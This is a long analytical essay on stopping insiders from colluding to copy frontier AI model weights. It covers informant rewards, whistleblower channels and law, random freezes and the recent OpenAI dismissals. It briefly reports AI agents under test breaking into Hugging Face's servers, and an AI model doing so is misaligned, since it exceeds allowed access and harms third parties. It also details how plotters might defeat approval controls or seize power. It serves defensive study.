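Because real plots are so rare, even a few false reports can outnumber the true ones. Suppose again that there is one real plot per 1,000 body-years, where a body-year is one approval body operating for one year. If someone reports 90 percent of plots, investigators receive 0.9 true reports in that time on average. If false reports arrive once per 100 body-years, investigators also receive ten of those. The share of reports that are true is

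0.9/(0.9 + 10) = 8.3 percent

A reward could make this worse. If it led to five times as many false reports, only 1.8 percent of reports would be true. Without that increase, persuading people to report every real plot would raise the share of true reports only to 9.1 percent, while halving the number of false reports would raise it to 15 percent.

An 8 percent chance of a plot is far too low to justify dismissing anyone, but high enough to justify delaying a request to copy model weights. Twenty approval bodies would receive about one false report every five years, so it would be practical to stop the suspect request and investigate each time. The investigators should keep the accusation confidential, because most of the people accused would be innocent.

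Corroboration can make the evidence much stronger. Suppose that an independent check confirms 80 percent of true reports and 5 percent of false ones. A report that passes has a 59 percent chance of being true, and one that also passes a second, unrelated check has a 96 percent chance. But more than a third of true reports would fail at least one of the two checks. Overseers should require a report to pass both before they punish someone or pay the full reward, but not before they stop the request.

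The best corroboration is something the informant could not have produced alone. An informant who has heard the plan may be able to name the files, their destination and the date before anyone submits the request. The investigators can put a hash of that prediction in the tamper-evident log and wait to see whether a request matches it. They should give less weight to a key share that the informant supplies, since conspirators can calculate the shares of innocent colleagues.

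Overseers should pay a small fixed sum for each report of an offer that they planted as a test. They can recognise these reports by checking their logged test plans. If approvers receive 200 tests for every real offer, almost every report will concern a test. Reporting an offer is still worth about $104,000 on average when the full reward is $21 million, because one in 201 offers is real.

### Deposits and penalties for lying

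Requiring a deposit with each report would discourage false ones. If a false report has a 1 percent chance of earning $21 million, it is worth $210,000 on average, and a deposit of about $212,000 would remove the profit. Few junior engineers could find that much money, and an honest one might reasonably fear losing it. The trust could lend the deposit, but a liar with no assets would then risk very little.

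Aubert and colleagues consider fining informants whose reports prosecutors cannot confirm. Investigators in their model sometimes mistake collusion for innocent cooperation, and sometimes mistake innocent cooperation for collusion. If the chances of the two errors add to less than one, some combination of reward and fine attracts true reports and discourages false ones. Suppose investigators fail to confirm half of true reports and wrongly confirm 1 percent of false ones. With a $21 million reward and a $250,000 fine, a truthful informant gains more than $10 million on average, while a liar loses about $38,000.

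This average includes an even chance that a truthful informant loses $250,000, which is a serious problem. Aubert and colleagues acknowledge that such a fine can deter truthful reports. It is safer to punish only people whom investigators can prove lied, and to protect those who were honestly mistaken. If investigators can prove half of all fabrications, the penalty has to be about twice as large, or $420,000. Dismissal and a criminal charge could easily be that bad for a well-paid engineer.

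### Starting a plot in order to sell it

An approver could also persuade two colleagues to join a plot, then report them and collect $21 million, much as some of the students formed cartels to betray their partners. A penalty for fabrication would not apply, because the report would be true.

Aubert and colleagues think the authorities should pay even the person who started a cartel, unless that person coerced the others. Firms would then become extremely cautious about accepting invitations to collude. The overseers' false offers have the same effect on approvers, but the overseers can limit how much pressure a tester applies. Someone hoping for a $21 million reward might spend months exploiting a colleague's debts or grievances. A person who started a plot in order to report it could also lose control of it, if the recruits turned out to be more determined.

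An instigator who confesses should therefore receive no money, even if the rules offer protection from prison. A recruit can still receive the reward, so the instigator has to fear being reported by anyone who joins. An approver who refuses an offer and reports it at once should receive at least as much as a recruit who confesses later, so that no one can earn a larger reward by joining first.

The conspirators might also stage a plot together and share the reward. This is unprofitable if the people who do not report lose more than the informant collects. With three conspirators, the informant would collect $21 million, while the other two would suffer penalties equivalent to losing $40 million in total. But once a plot's chance of success passes about 6 percent, the reward needed to make reporting more attractive than joining exceeds $40 million, even before any compensation for a lost career.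 Rewards large enough to make up for weak security would therefore make staged plots profitable. Paying only the first informant is essential, because three people who could each collect $21 million would have a strong reason to invent a conspiracy.

### Contracts that pay a traitor

Computer scientists have designed systems that pay informants automatically through smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. *Earn While You Reveal* (Abadi, 2023) draws on three contracts for a client who gives the same computing task to two servers. Under the Prisoner's Contract, each server leaves a deposit, and one that cheats can lose it to an honest partner. The servers can respond with a Colluder's Contract, which makes their secret agreement enforceable. The Traitor's Contract protects a server that reports the agreement, which makes betrayal worthwhile again.

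*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to "watchtowers", computers that earn money by checking blockchain transactions for errors. The watchtowers' operators can save effort by agreeing on an answer without doing the work. When the analysis allows for such agreements, operators do better by colluding, and the watchtowers become useless. The researchers therefore pay any colluder who secretly exposes the group. The others can tell that someone has betrayed them but not who, and the researchers predict that rational operators will not start to collude. They ran a network of ten operators on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, but their case that the payments prevent collusion rests on game theory.

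A program can pay a reward automatically when a computer can check the evidence, such as conflicting answers from two servers. But people have to decide most claims about a plot among approvers, because a program cannot judge, for example, whether a chief executive's remark over dinner was a bribe. A smart contract could still hold part of the reward fund in public view, so that an approver thinking about reporting a plot could confirm the money was there without asking anyone at the company.

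## Protecting approvers who report

A reward of $21 million does little for an approver who expects to lose her job the morning after she reports, or who cannot reach anyone with the power to stop the request. Protection matters most early in a plot, when there is least to report. For example, a colleague tells an approver over lunch that a request to copy model weights may come up next month, that it would be best not to ask questions, and that friends will look after her. He names no sum, she agrees to nothing, and nobody has filed a request. Overseers would want to hear about this conversation, but it has probably broken no law, and the only evidence is her account, which he can deny.

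### Reporting on the day of the approach

A good channel sends an approver's report to several recipients at the same time, and different people have the power to appoint and dismiss each one. The recipients could be, for example, an investigator inside the developer, a government office (perhaps the one that grants immunity to conspirators who confess), and a retired judge paid by the trustees of the reward fund.

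If a report goes to three recipients and each has an independent 5 percent chance of colluding with the plotters, the chance that all three are colluding is only 1 in 8,000. But the chance that at least one of them warns the plotters is 14 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single recipient. Each recipient therefore needs the authority to freeze the act without the others' approval, so that a warning comes too late to help the plotters.

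A plausible report should be enough for a freeze, and the other two recipients could lift it early if they both found the report baseless. This safeguard against frivolous reports weakens security only slightly, because conspirators would control two or more recipients only 0.7 percent of the time under the same assumptions. If the freeze comes during a compulsory wait, the machine can keep the countdown running on everyone's screen and then withhold the weights, so that the conspirators aren't warned.

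The recipients also need a deadline, because otherwise people who find a warning inconvenient can leave it unanswered. They might have an hour to acknowledge a report and twelve hours to decide on a freeze, and the machine would freeze the act automatically if none of them answered. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress, who wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring of new models during tests. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers said the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

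Some approvers will know classified facts, especially if a government runs the project or uses the model for defence. Disclosing them to an outside recipient who lacks a security clearance could be a crime. In the United States, a 1998 law lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

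A three-week reporting route is too slow for a plot that could finish in two days, and it can take even longer. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The acting director of national intelligence, a Trump appointee, withheld it at first, so it took about six weeks to reach the congressional intelligence committees.

An approval body can avoid much of this delay by splitting the report in two. The first message would contain no classified information, only a request's reference number or the kind of act to freeze. The approver would then give the details in person to a recipient with the right clearance. At least one recipient outside the approver's agency should hold clearance for every programme the approvers oversee.

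### Anonymity in a body of five

Many reporting systems protect people by hiding their names. That works in a company of ten thousand, where any of dozens of people could have made a complaint about false accounts. But in an approval body of five, the conspirators know whom they have approached. If the overseers freeze the act the day after the conspirators spoke to one approver, they will know who reported it, and if they spoke to two, both will be obvious suspects.

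A plotter can narrow down who reported the plot by telling each recruit a different date for the request. If the overseers act just before the 14th, the plotter will suspect the recruit who was given that date. The content of a report can also identify its source if it includes a remark that only two people heard. Investigators should therefore never repeat the approver's words to the suspect, and a freeze should cover every act of the same kind, whatever date she gave.

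Hiding the act of reporting is easier. During the compulsory wait before a grave act, the reviewers could interview every member of the panel separately, for the same length of time. An approver could then report a plot during her interview without standing out from her colleagues. But the plotters would still see that someone had stopped their request, and they would remember whom they had approached.

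### Acting without a report

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model a monitor who sees whether an agent misbehaves and can report it to a principal, who cannot verify the report. The agent threatens to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes only after a report, every intervention exposes the monitor, and a serious enough threat keeps the monitor silent. They propose weakening the link between reports and interventions by having the principal sometimes intervene when nobody has reported anything.

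Suppose that overseers freeze every request that an approver reports, and also freeze 30 percent of the others at random. If an approver who hears of a plot reports it 40 percent of the time, the chance that a freeze followed a report is

0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 69 percent

Without the random freezes it would be 100 percent. A vindictive plotter might punish someone on a 69 percent suspicion, but the random freezes have a second effect. Let p₁ be the chance of a freeze after a report, p₀ the chance without one, and L the approver's loss if the plotters retaliate after every freeze. Compared with staying silent, reporting costs her

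(p₁ − p₀)L

If L is a career worth $10 million, random freezes reduce the cost of reporting for an approver from $10 million to $7 million, because she may be punished even if she stays silent. To keep the threat credible, the plotters also have to punish silent approvers, whose votes they need, in 30 percent of cases.

In the model, the principal can also lower p₁, the chance of intervening after a report, by ignoring some reports. Ignoring a report about the theft of a powerful model is too dangerous, so overseers have to raise p₀, the chance of intervening without a report. Random audits and reviewers' power to stop a request already cause some freezes. Overseers should add others that no report prompted, and never announce the reason for any freeze.

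Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show why a lack of complaints is not reassuring. Five years without a report may mean that nobody has approached the approvers, or that plotters have frightened them into silence. The planted offers described earlier help distinguish these cases, because overseers know how many were made and can count how many the approvers reported.

### The survey in Bangladesh

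Laura Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues applied the idea to a survey in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023). They telephoned workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh and asked whether their managers had threatened or harassed them. The computer recorded some workers' answers as given. For the others, it recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. With this method, which the researchers call garbling, a manager who saw a recorded complaint could not conclude that the worker had made one.

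| Type of behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Implied rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 14% |

The researchers can remove the false complaints from the totals because they know how often the computer adds them. For example, if the computer turns one "no" in five into a "yes", and 25 percent of the recorded answers are "yes", the true share is (0.25 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 6.25 percent. They also tried building more rapport with workers and leaving out questions that identified a worker's team. Neither change significantly increased reporting, so promising a little more anonymity achieved less than making each recorded answer deniable.

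This is good evidence that frightened people speak more freely when a record does not expose them. The extra reports could include some false ones, although a worker gained little by inventing harassment. The larger difficulty for AI is that garbling is most useful for measuring how common a problem is among many people. With twenty approvers and the same rate of garbling, each round of questions would produce about four false alarms. A real approach might come only once in decades, so overseers would learn almost nothing from a single "yes".

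But a "yes" could trigger a private interview. Once a week, the overseers could ask every approver whether anyone had sounded them out. They would then interview anyone who answered "yes", along with about four approvers chosen at random by a computer. The approver from the lunch would be one of five people called in that week, and she could explain the rest in person. She would still need the direct channel for urgent reports that couldn't wait a week.

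### Holding a complaint until a second one arrives

A reporting escrow deals with the fear of being the only accuser. Someone deposits a complaint with an intermediary, who keeps it sealed until another person complains about the same individual. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in *Information Escrows* (2012). Callisto, an American non-profit, built one for reporting sexual assault on university campuses. Victims can record the perpetrator's identity, and a counsellor contacts them if someone else has named the same person.

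Escrows are best suited to catching repeat offenders whose victims do not know of each other. A plotter among approvers may approach only two people and act within days. As before, r is the chance that a person approached reports the plot. If r is 0.4, at least one of the two reports 64 percent of the time, but both report, as an escrow requires, only 16 percent of the time. If r is 0.1, the figures are 19 percent and 1 percent. An escrow would probably make approvers more willing to come forward, but to work as well as an ordinary channel it would have to raise r from 0.4 to 0.8, or from 0.1 to about 0.44. Even then, the second complaint might arrive after the weights were gone.

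A plotter could also file a complaint about himself to learn whether someone else had already filed one. When complaints match, the escrow should therefore notify only the people meant to receive them, never the people who filed.

Escrows are still useful for suspicions too slight to justify an accusation, but a report of an explicit offer to collude should never go into one. A colleague who asks about an approver's debts and political views may be recruiting her or just a nosy friend. The approver could deposit a note that is released if a second approver describes something similar, or as soon as that colleague files a request for a guarded act.

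### Californian law

In most places, legal protection for a person who makes a report depends on what the report is about. California is the most important jurisdiction because most leading AI developers have their headquarters there. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the state's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to a government agency or within the company. An approver might qualify if she reported what she reasonably believed was a colleague's offer of a bribe, but a promise that friends would look after her may be too vague to count as a violation.

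Trade-secret law has a similar gap. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Until the law changes, an approver should keep technical details out of her first report. To freeze the act, the recipients need only its type, the names and the dates.

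California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against "covered employees" who report concerns. These are employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities, even if legal, pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

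The Act defines that risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's control, or commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition does not clearly cover a small group using a model to take over a government if people control the model throughout.

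An approver on the developer's staff is probably a covered employee, but an approver from a university, an audit firm or a ministry is not. Even the employee would struggle to show that the lunch conversation met the definition of catastrophic risk. The danger also has to come from the developer's activities, whereas a plot by two employees is directed against the developer. The Act requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, which have to cover protection of the weights against insiders. Her position would improve once someone broke that framework, but by then the request might already have gone through.

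Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who reported every month and inform its officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in the report. This schedule suits an inquiry into careless testing, but a plot among approvers could begin and end between two updates.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who is eligible for protection and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. The version that LawAI analysed before enactment would have protected contractors as well as employees. LawAI already thought that version's requirements were hard to meet, partly because a serious risk might fall outside the listed types of harm. The final law relaxed one requirement by lowering the number of potential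 victims from 100 to 50, but this may make no difference to an approver who reports collusion.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would come closer to protecting her. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and the House has a companion bill. It had not become law by July 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

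Bullock and Arnold explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the bill would cover security vulnerabilities that could let someone steal model weights, even if the developer had broken no law. An approver who is looking for accomplices is arguably such a vulnerability, because the quorum helps keep the weights secure. If so, the bill would protect a report of the lunch conversation. No court has tested this interpretation, and the developer could reply that one ambiguous remark is not a security vulnerability.

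The bill's other route is less promising. It protects reports about a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. This wording gives less protection to approvers who act quickly. If an approver reports on the first day, the company has had no time to respond, so it has not yet failed to respond appropriately.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose deleting this phrase. They argue that no comparable federal statute makes whistleblowers prove both a danger and an inadequate response, and that an employer could use any cosmetic response as a defence. Without the phrase, the approver would need only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger. Bullock and Arnold expect reports of highly speculative future harms to remain unprotected, so her case would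 still be open to dispute.

Several of the other July 2026 proposals would matter to an approval body:

- The law would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The bill as introduced covers only current and former employees and independent contractors, which probably excludes an approver whom a university or a government appoints.
- It would protect people who help a colleague to report, or who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would break the law. An approver who withheld consent under pressure could rely on this second protection if the act was illegal.
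- If an employer punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, a court would presume retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise.
- A whistleblower could keep her job while the case went on if there was reasonable cause to suspect retaliation.
- Compensation would explicitly include company shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with roughly half of it in shares.
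- Withdrawing sponsorship for a foreign employee's visa because of a report would count as retaliation.

They would also add fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, and prison terms for individuals who retaliate deliberately. The bill as introduced requires a company that loses a case to pay double back pay and other compensation, but imposes no separate penalty. A plotter who expects to control a powerful model will not worry much about a fine, but prison terms might deter the managers and personnel staff whose help the plotter needs to remove an approver who is in the way.

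The bill also limits protection to reports made to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with authority to investigate. Bullock and Arnold conclude that it would probably not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure of unclassified information when other channels had failed, would be futile, or would be too slow for an imminent danger. As written, the bill might not protect an approver who reported only to the retired judge in the earlier example. Sending every report to a government office as well would give the approver a recipient the bill covers.

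### European rules

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects a wider range of people, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, job applicants and colleagues who help with a report. Since August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep them adequately secure. The directive also protects people who report reasonable suspicions about breaches that are "very likely to occur".

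A plan to steal the weights would probably involve such a breach. One conversation over lunch may not make a theft "very likely", although the approver would have a stronger case if the colleague had named a date or described the request. If her employer later punished her, the employer would have to prove that her report was not the reason.

The directive's timetable is slow. An organisation has seven days to acknowledge an internal report and three months after that to say what it has done. A whistleblower can go public if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger, but the directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws. It also works through the national laws of member states, so it would probably do little for an approver who works in California for an American company. The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous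 reports in November 2025, so approvers in Europe can at least report to a body that no developer controls.

| Rule | Approvers it covers | Protection for reporting the lunch conversation |
|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | Employees | Only if she reasonably believes that someone broke a law |
| SB 53 | Employees who manage critical risks | Doubtful, since the harm may not fit the definition |
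| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | Employees and contractors | Probable, if courts treat a corrupt approver as a security vulnerability |
| The same bill with the July 2026 amendments | Also outsiders with access under a written agreement | Probable, with a second route through danger to the public |
| EU directive | Most people who work with the developer in the EU | Possible, if a breach is very likely |

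The only rule likely to protect her in the United States is therefore one that Congress has not passed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Legal protection also depends on agreement about what someone disclosed and why their employer punished them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said its investigation had confirmed breaches of its procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). After the researchers published a reply, OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

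OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons for the dismissals. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its rules on handling information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) says the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI had other reasons to worry about insiders, since the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers, whom the authorities accused of bugging a room where executives met.

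The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and write that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each of them describes a different dispute:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that the company had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says that OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR.
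- Wang says that the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and according to the letter its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed and believed that senior leaders supported the work. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by whistleblower advocates, quotes him as saying OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

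Balesni also wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denies this and told reporters that it had not abandoned its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

An outsider cannot tell from these statements who is right. Both accounts could be true, because someone can have serious safety concerns and also break a confidentiality rule. To settle the matter, a neutral investigator would need to see the messages, the rules in force when the researchers sent them, and the permissions managers had given. In a letter of 29 October, four weeks after the news broke, twenty House Democrats were still asking OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them.

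The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punishes whistleblowers. It is only indirectly relevant to collusion, since none of the three was an approver reporting a plot. But it shows how quickly a disclosure can become a dispute about the person who made it. The researchers say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, though this is an impression that nobody has measured. Even if OpenAI acted properly, employees could become more cautious because the company has not explained what the three did wrong.

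During the investigation, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, according to Constantin. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Disappearing messages make sense both for someone who fears retaliation and for someone who is leaking secrets, so an approver who improvises a private way to report a plot may look guilty. She may also destroy her own evidence. She would not need to improvise if she had an official channel that she could reach from a device her employer has no right to inspect.

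New whistleblower laws might not have settled this dispute, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside organisations such as METR and Redwood among the recipients of a protected report. Whether the conversations with them were legitimate would still depend largely on what OpenAI had allowed. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. An approval body needs equally clear rules about who may receive a report and what the report may contain.

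### Terms to agree before an approver serves

A contract can protect an approver where the law does not. Before she takes up the post, the developer and her employer, if that is a different organisation, should promise not to punish her for telling the named recipients about any approach, even if no one has broken the law. The promise should cover honest mistakes but not proven lies.

The contract should also require disputes to go to an arbitrator whom the developer did not choose. To dismiss an approver, the developer would have to give the arbitrator written reasons and evidence. It could suspend her access to the approval system at once, since she might be dangerous, but it would have to keep paying her and let her shares vest until the arbitrator decided. If the developer had no way to remove an approver who had filed a report, a corrupt approver could file one simply to protect her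 position.

These terms have to apply to every approver all the time. If they took effect only after a report, the plotters could identify who had reported them as soon as they saw that the developer could not dismiss someone. An approver who leaves for ordinary reasons should receive the same review, for the same length of time, as one who has exposed a conspiracy.

The trust that holds the reward fund should also hold money for legal costs, because a dismissed engineer may face a company that can afford years of litigation. The trust could pay for a lawyer from the first day, without asking whether the report was true. An approver who had a worrying conversation at lunch could then call that lawyer the same afternoon, before deciding whether the conversation meant anything.

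## Testing the combined measures against hard cases

An approval body would use these measures together, so it needs to know how well they work in combination. The example below builds one design step by step and then drops its most convenient assumption. Every input is an assumption, and none comes from measurement:

- One approver leads the plot, which needs three consents to release a model's weights.
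- Each person the leader approaches reports the plot with chance 0.1. Leniency, rewards and protection together raise that chance to 0.4. Anyone who doesn't report joins.
- People decide independently of one another.
- The conspirators get one draw of the panel and no second attempt.
- Reviewers outside the panel stop 80 percent of corrupt approvals.
- Success would bring each conspirator $1 billion, and every failed plot ends in punishment.

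### From a fixed panel to the full design

With a fixed panel of five, the plot has the same 0.81 chance of success as in the earlier recruiting example, and the penalty needed to deter each conspirator is $4.3 billion. Raising the chance of a report to 0.4 cuts the plot's chance of success to 0.36 and the required penalty to $563 million, which is still more than almost anyone could lose.

Drawing the panel from a pool of twenty has a much larger effect. The conspirators need ten people in the pool for an even chance of controlling a panel, so the leader has to recruit nine. The chance that none of the nine reports the plot is 0.6 to the power of 9, or about 0.01. The draw halves that to 0.005, and the review lets a fifth of the remaining plots through, so the overall chance of success is about 0.001.

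| Design | Plot's chance of success | Penalty needed per conspirator |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel of five, 0.1 chance of a report | 0.81 | $4.3 billion |
| Same panel, 0.4 chance of a report | 0.36 | $563 million |
| Panel drawn from twenty, ten conspirators | 0.005 | $5.1 million |
| Same, with a review that stops 80 percent | 0.001 | $1.0 million |
| Same, with a 10 percent chance that the whole pool obeys one leader | 0.021 | $21 million |

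A careful plotter would stop at six conspirators. They control only 13 percent of panels, but the leader has to approach five people instead of nine, and the plot's chance of success after the review is 0.002. This doubles the penalty needed to deter the plot, to $2 million. If the authorities also punish only half of failed plots, the penalty needed doubles again to about $4 million. That is still well below the $20 million that earlier examples assigned to dismissal, ruin and prison combined.

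### When the whole pool obeys one leader

The last row of the table does not assume that the people in the pool are independent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they all obey the leader, perhaps because the leader chose them, and that nobody reports if they do. The leader then controls every panel, and only the review can stop the plot. The plot's chance of success is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, plus a little for the cases in which the pool is independent. That is about twenty times the chance in the row above, and the penalty needed rises to $21 million, just above the $20 million available.

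Further rewards for reporting would barely help. Raising the chance of a report from 40 to 60 percent lowers the penalty needed for deterrence only from $21.3 million to $20.4 million, because nobody in an obedient pool will report for any reward. Cutting the chance of an obedient pool from 10 to 1 percent lowers the penalty to $3 million, and a review that stops 98 percent of corrupt approvals lowers it to $2.1 million. Once reporting is reasonably likely, overseers should therefore spend additional money on independent appointments and better reviewers.

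The 0.021 also averages over an outsider's uncertainty about who will obey the leader. A leader who is sure the pool will obey has only the review to get past and succeeds one time in five, so the penalty would have to be $250 million. If the reviewers also obey the leader, no penalty is large enough to deter collusion.

Safety engineers meet the same problem in backup equipment. They assume that a share of failures will disable a machine and its backups together, because multiplying the separate chances of failure would make the plant look far too safe. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied this thinking to people and warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security, partly because each new guard might be working for the attackers. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a generic security system, and the results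 supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about failures with a shared cause.

The argument has limits. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a disaster, while one among twenty makes little difference. The same is true of a pool of approvers, as long as the traitor cannot recruit the others. Bunn also pointed out that there is no public data on how strong these shared failures are. The 10 percent in the example is also a guess, so an assessor should try several values.

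Many security managers would set the probability of collusion close to zero. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a survey of nuclear security experts in which most called a single insider a highly credible threat, but nobody said the same of several insiders working together. Yet about 10 percent of the crimes in one database of insider crime were conspiracies. In 1998, a group of insiders at a large Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

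### How the measures affect one another

The random draw makes leniency much more effective. Suppose that failure costs a conspirator $20 million and that the first to confess escapes the penalty. On a fixed panel with no review, a plot that nobody reports is certain to succeed, so a conspirator with two partners does better by staying silent even if each partner is only 14 percent likely to stay silent. In the full design, an unreported plot with ten conspirators succeeds one time in ten, and a conspirator does better by staying silent only if each of the nine partners is at least 83 percent likely to stay silent.

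Few people trust nine colleagues enough to propose collusion to them, and rotation keeps that trust from developing. But rotation also increases the number of former members who know which checks are weak. A plotter can ask any of them about those weaknesses, so the promise of rewards and protection for reporting such approaches should continue after an approver leaves.

Leniency depends on the log, because a court might not convict on one conspirator's word against another's. Investigators can check a confession against signed consents and a logged prediction. Conspirators who know this have more reason to fear that one of them will confess.

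Reviews give informants cover, as random freezes do. If an approver reports 40 percent of plots and reviewers stop 80 percent of the rest, only 45 percent of the stopped plots will have involved an informant. A good review therefore discourages retaliation as well as catching corrupt requests.

Adding people to a check can also weaken it, because each may leave the work to the others. In 2009, an army psychiatrist, Nidal Hasan, killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. Two offices of a counter-terrorism task force had already known of his emails to a suspected terrorist, but according to Bunn and Sagan, each office thought the other was watching his messages, and neither was. The deadlines for those who receive an approver's report guard against the same failure.

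The right number of reviewers depends on how much of this shirking occurs. Suppose one reviewer alone stops 80 percent of corrupt approvals. In the kind of model Sagan used, each additional person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two reviewers together then stop 88 percent, a third adds nothing, and five stop only 67 percent. In one of Bunn's alternatives, each additional person multiplies everyone's rate by 0.85, so two reviewers stop 90 percent and five stop 93 percent. Two reviewers is sensible under either assumption, and giving them different things to check should reduce the shirking.

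### A leader who controls the safeguards

A chief executive who appoints the approvers, hires the auditors and runs the reporting channel can defeat most of these measures without secretly recruiting anyone. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many protections on the way to seizing power, and recommends security that holds even against senior executives. Such a leader would probably weaken the safeguards one at a time, for example by cutting a budget or streamlining a procedure.

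The best response is to require approval for changes to the safeguards themselves. Shrinking the pool, replacing the auditor or shortening the waiting period would then need the consent of people outside the developer. The machine that holds the weights should also block the most serious actions whenever any part of the design is missing, so that a leader would gain nothing by dismissing the reviewers.

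In the example, dividing control between institutions reduces both the plot's chance of success and the penalty needed. If the leader who commands the pool always commands the reviewers too, the plot succeeds about 10 percent of the time, and the penalty needed is $112 million. If the reviewers belong to another institution, with a separate 10 percent chance of obeying the leader, the figures fall to about 3 percent and $30 million.

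Punishment cannot deter a head of government who also controls the prosecutors. The other measures must make the seizure less likely to succeed and less valuable. Forethought suggests that several independent groups should have access to the most capable systems, and that armies should buy AI from more than one supplier, so that nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup. A leader who captured one approval body would then face others with comparable AI.

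### Approvers moved by ideology or fear

People who have served long and are trusted can still change allegiance. In June 1984 the Indian government attacked Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple in Amritsar. After death threats against the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, officials put more guards at her residence, mainly to stop an attack from outside. Some proposed moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, because removing people of one community from her house would have contradicted her claim to be secular. On 31 October two of these bodyguards, one her favourite and the other a recent recruit, killed her.

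Excluding every Sikh from Indira Gandhi's bodyguard would have been unjust to the loyal guards, and an approval body that screened people by creed would soon contain only those who shared its leader's creed. Bunn and Sagan draw the better lesson that no organisation should assume its people will stay loyal. Penalties and rewards are unlikely to sway an approver who believes in the colluders' cause, so the body has to rely on members who do not share that belief. If members have varied political commitments, a cause that attracts one is likely to repel another, who will then report the approach.

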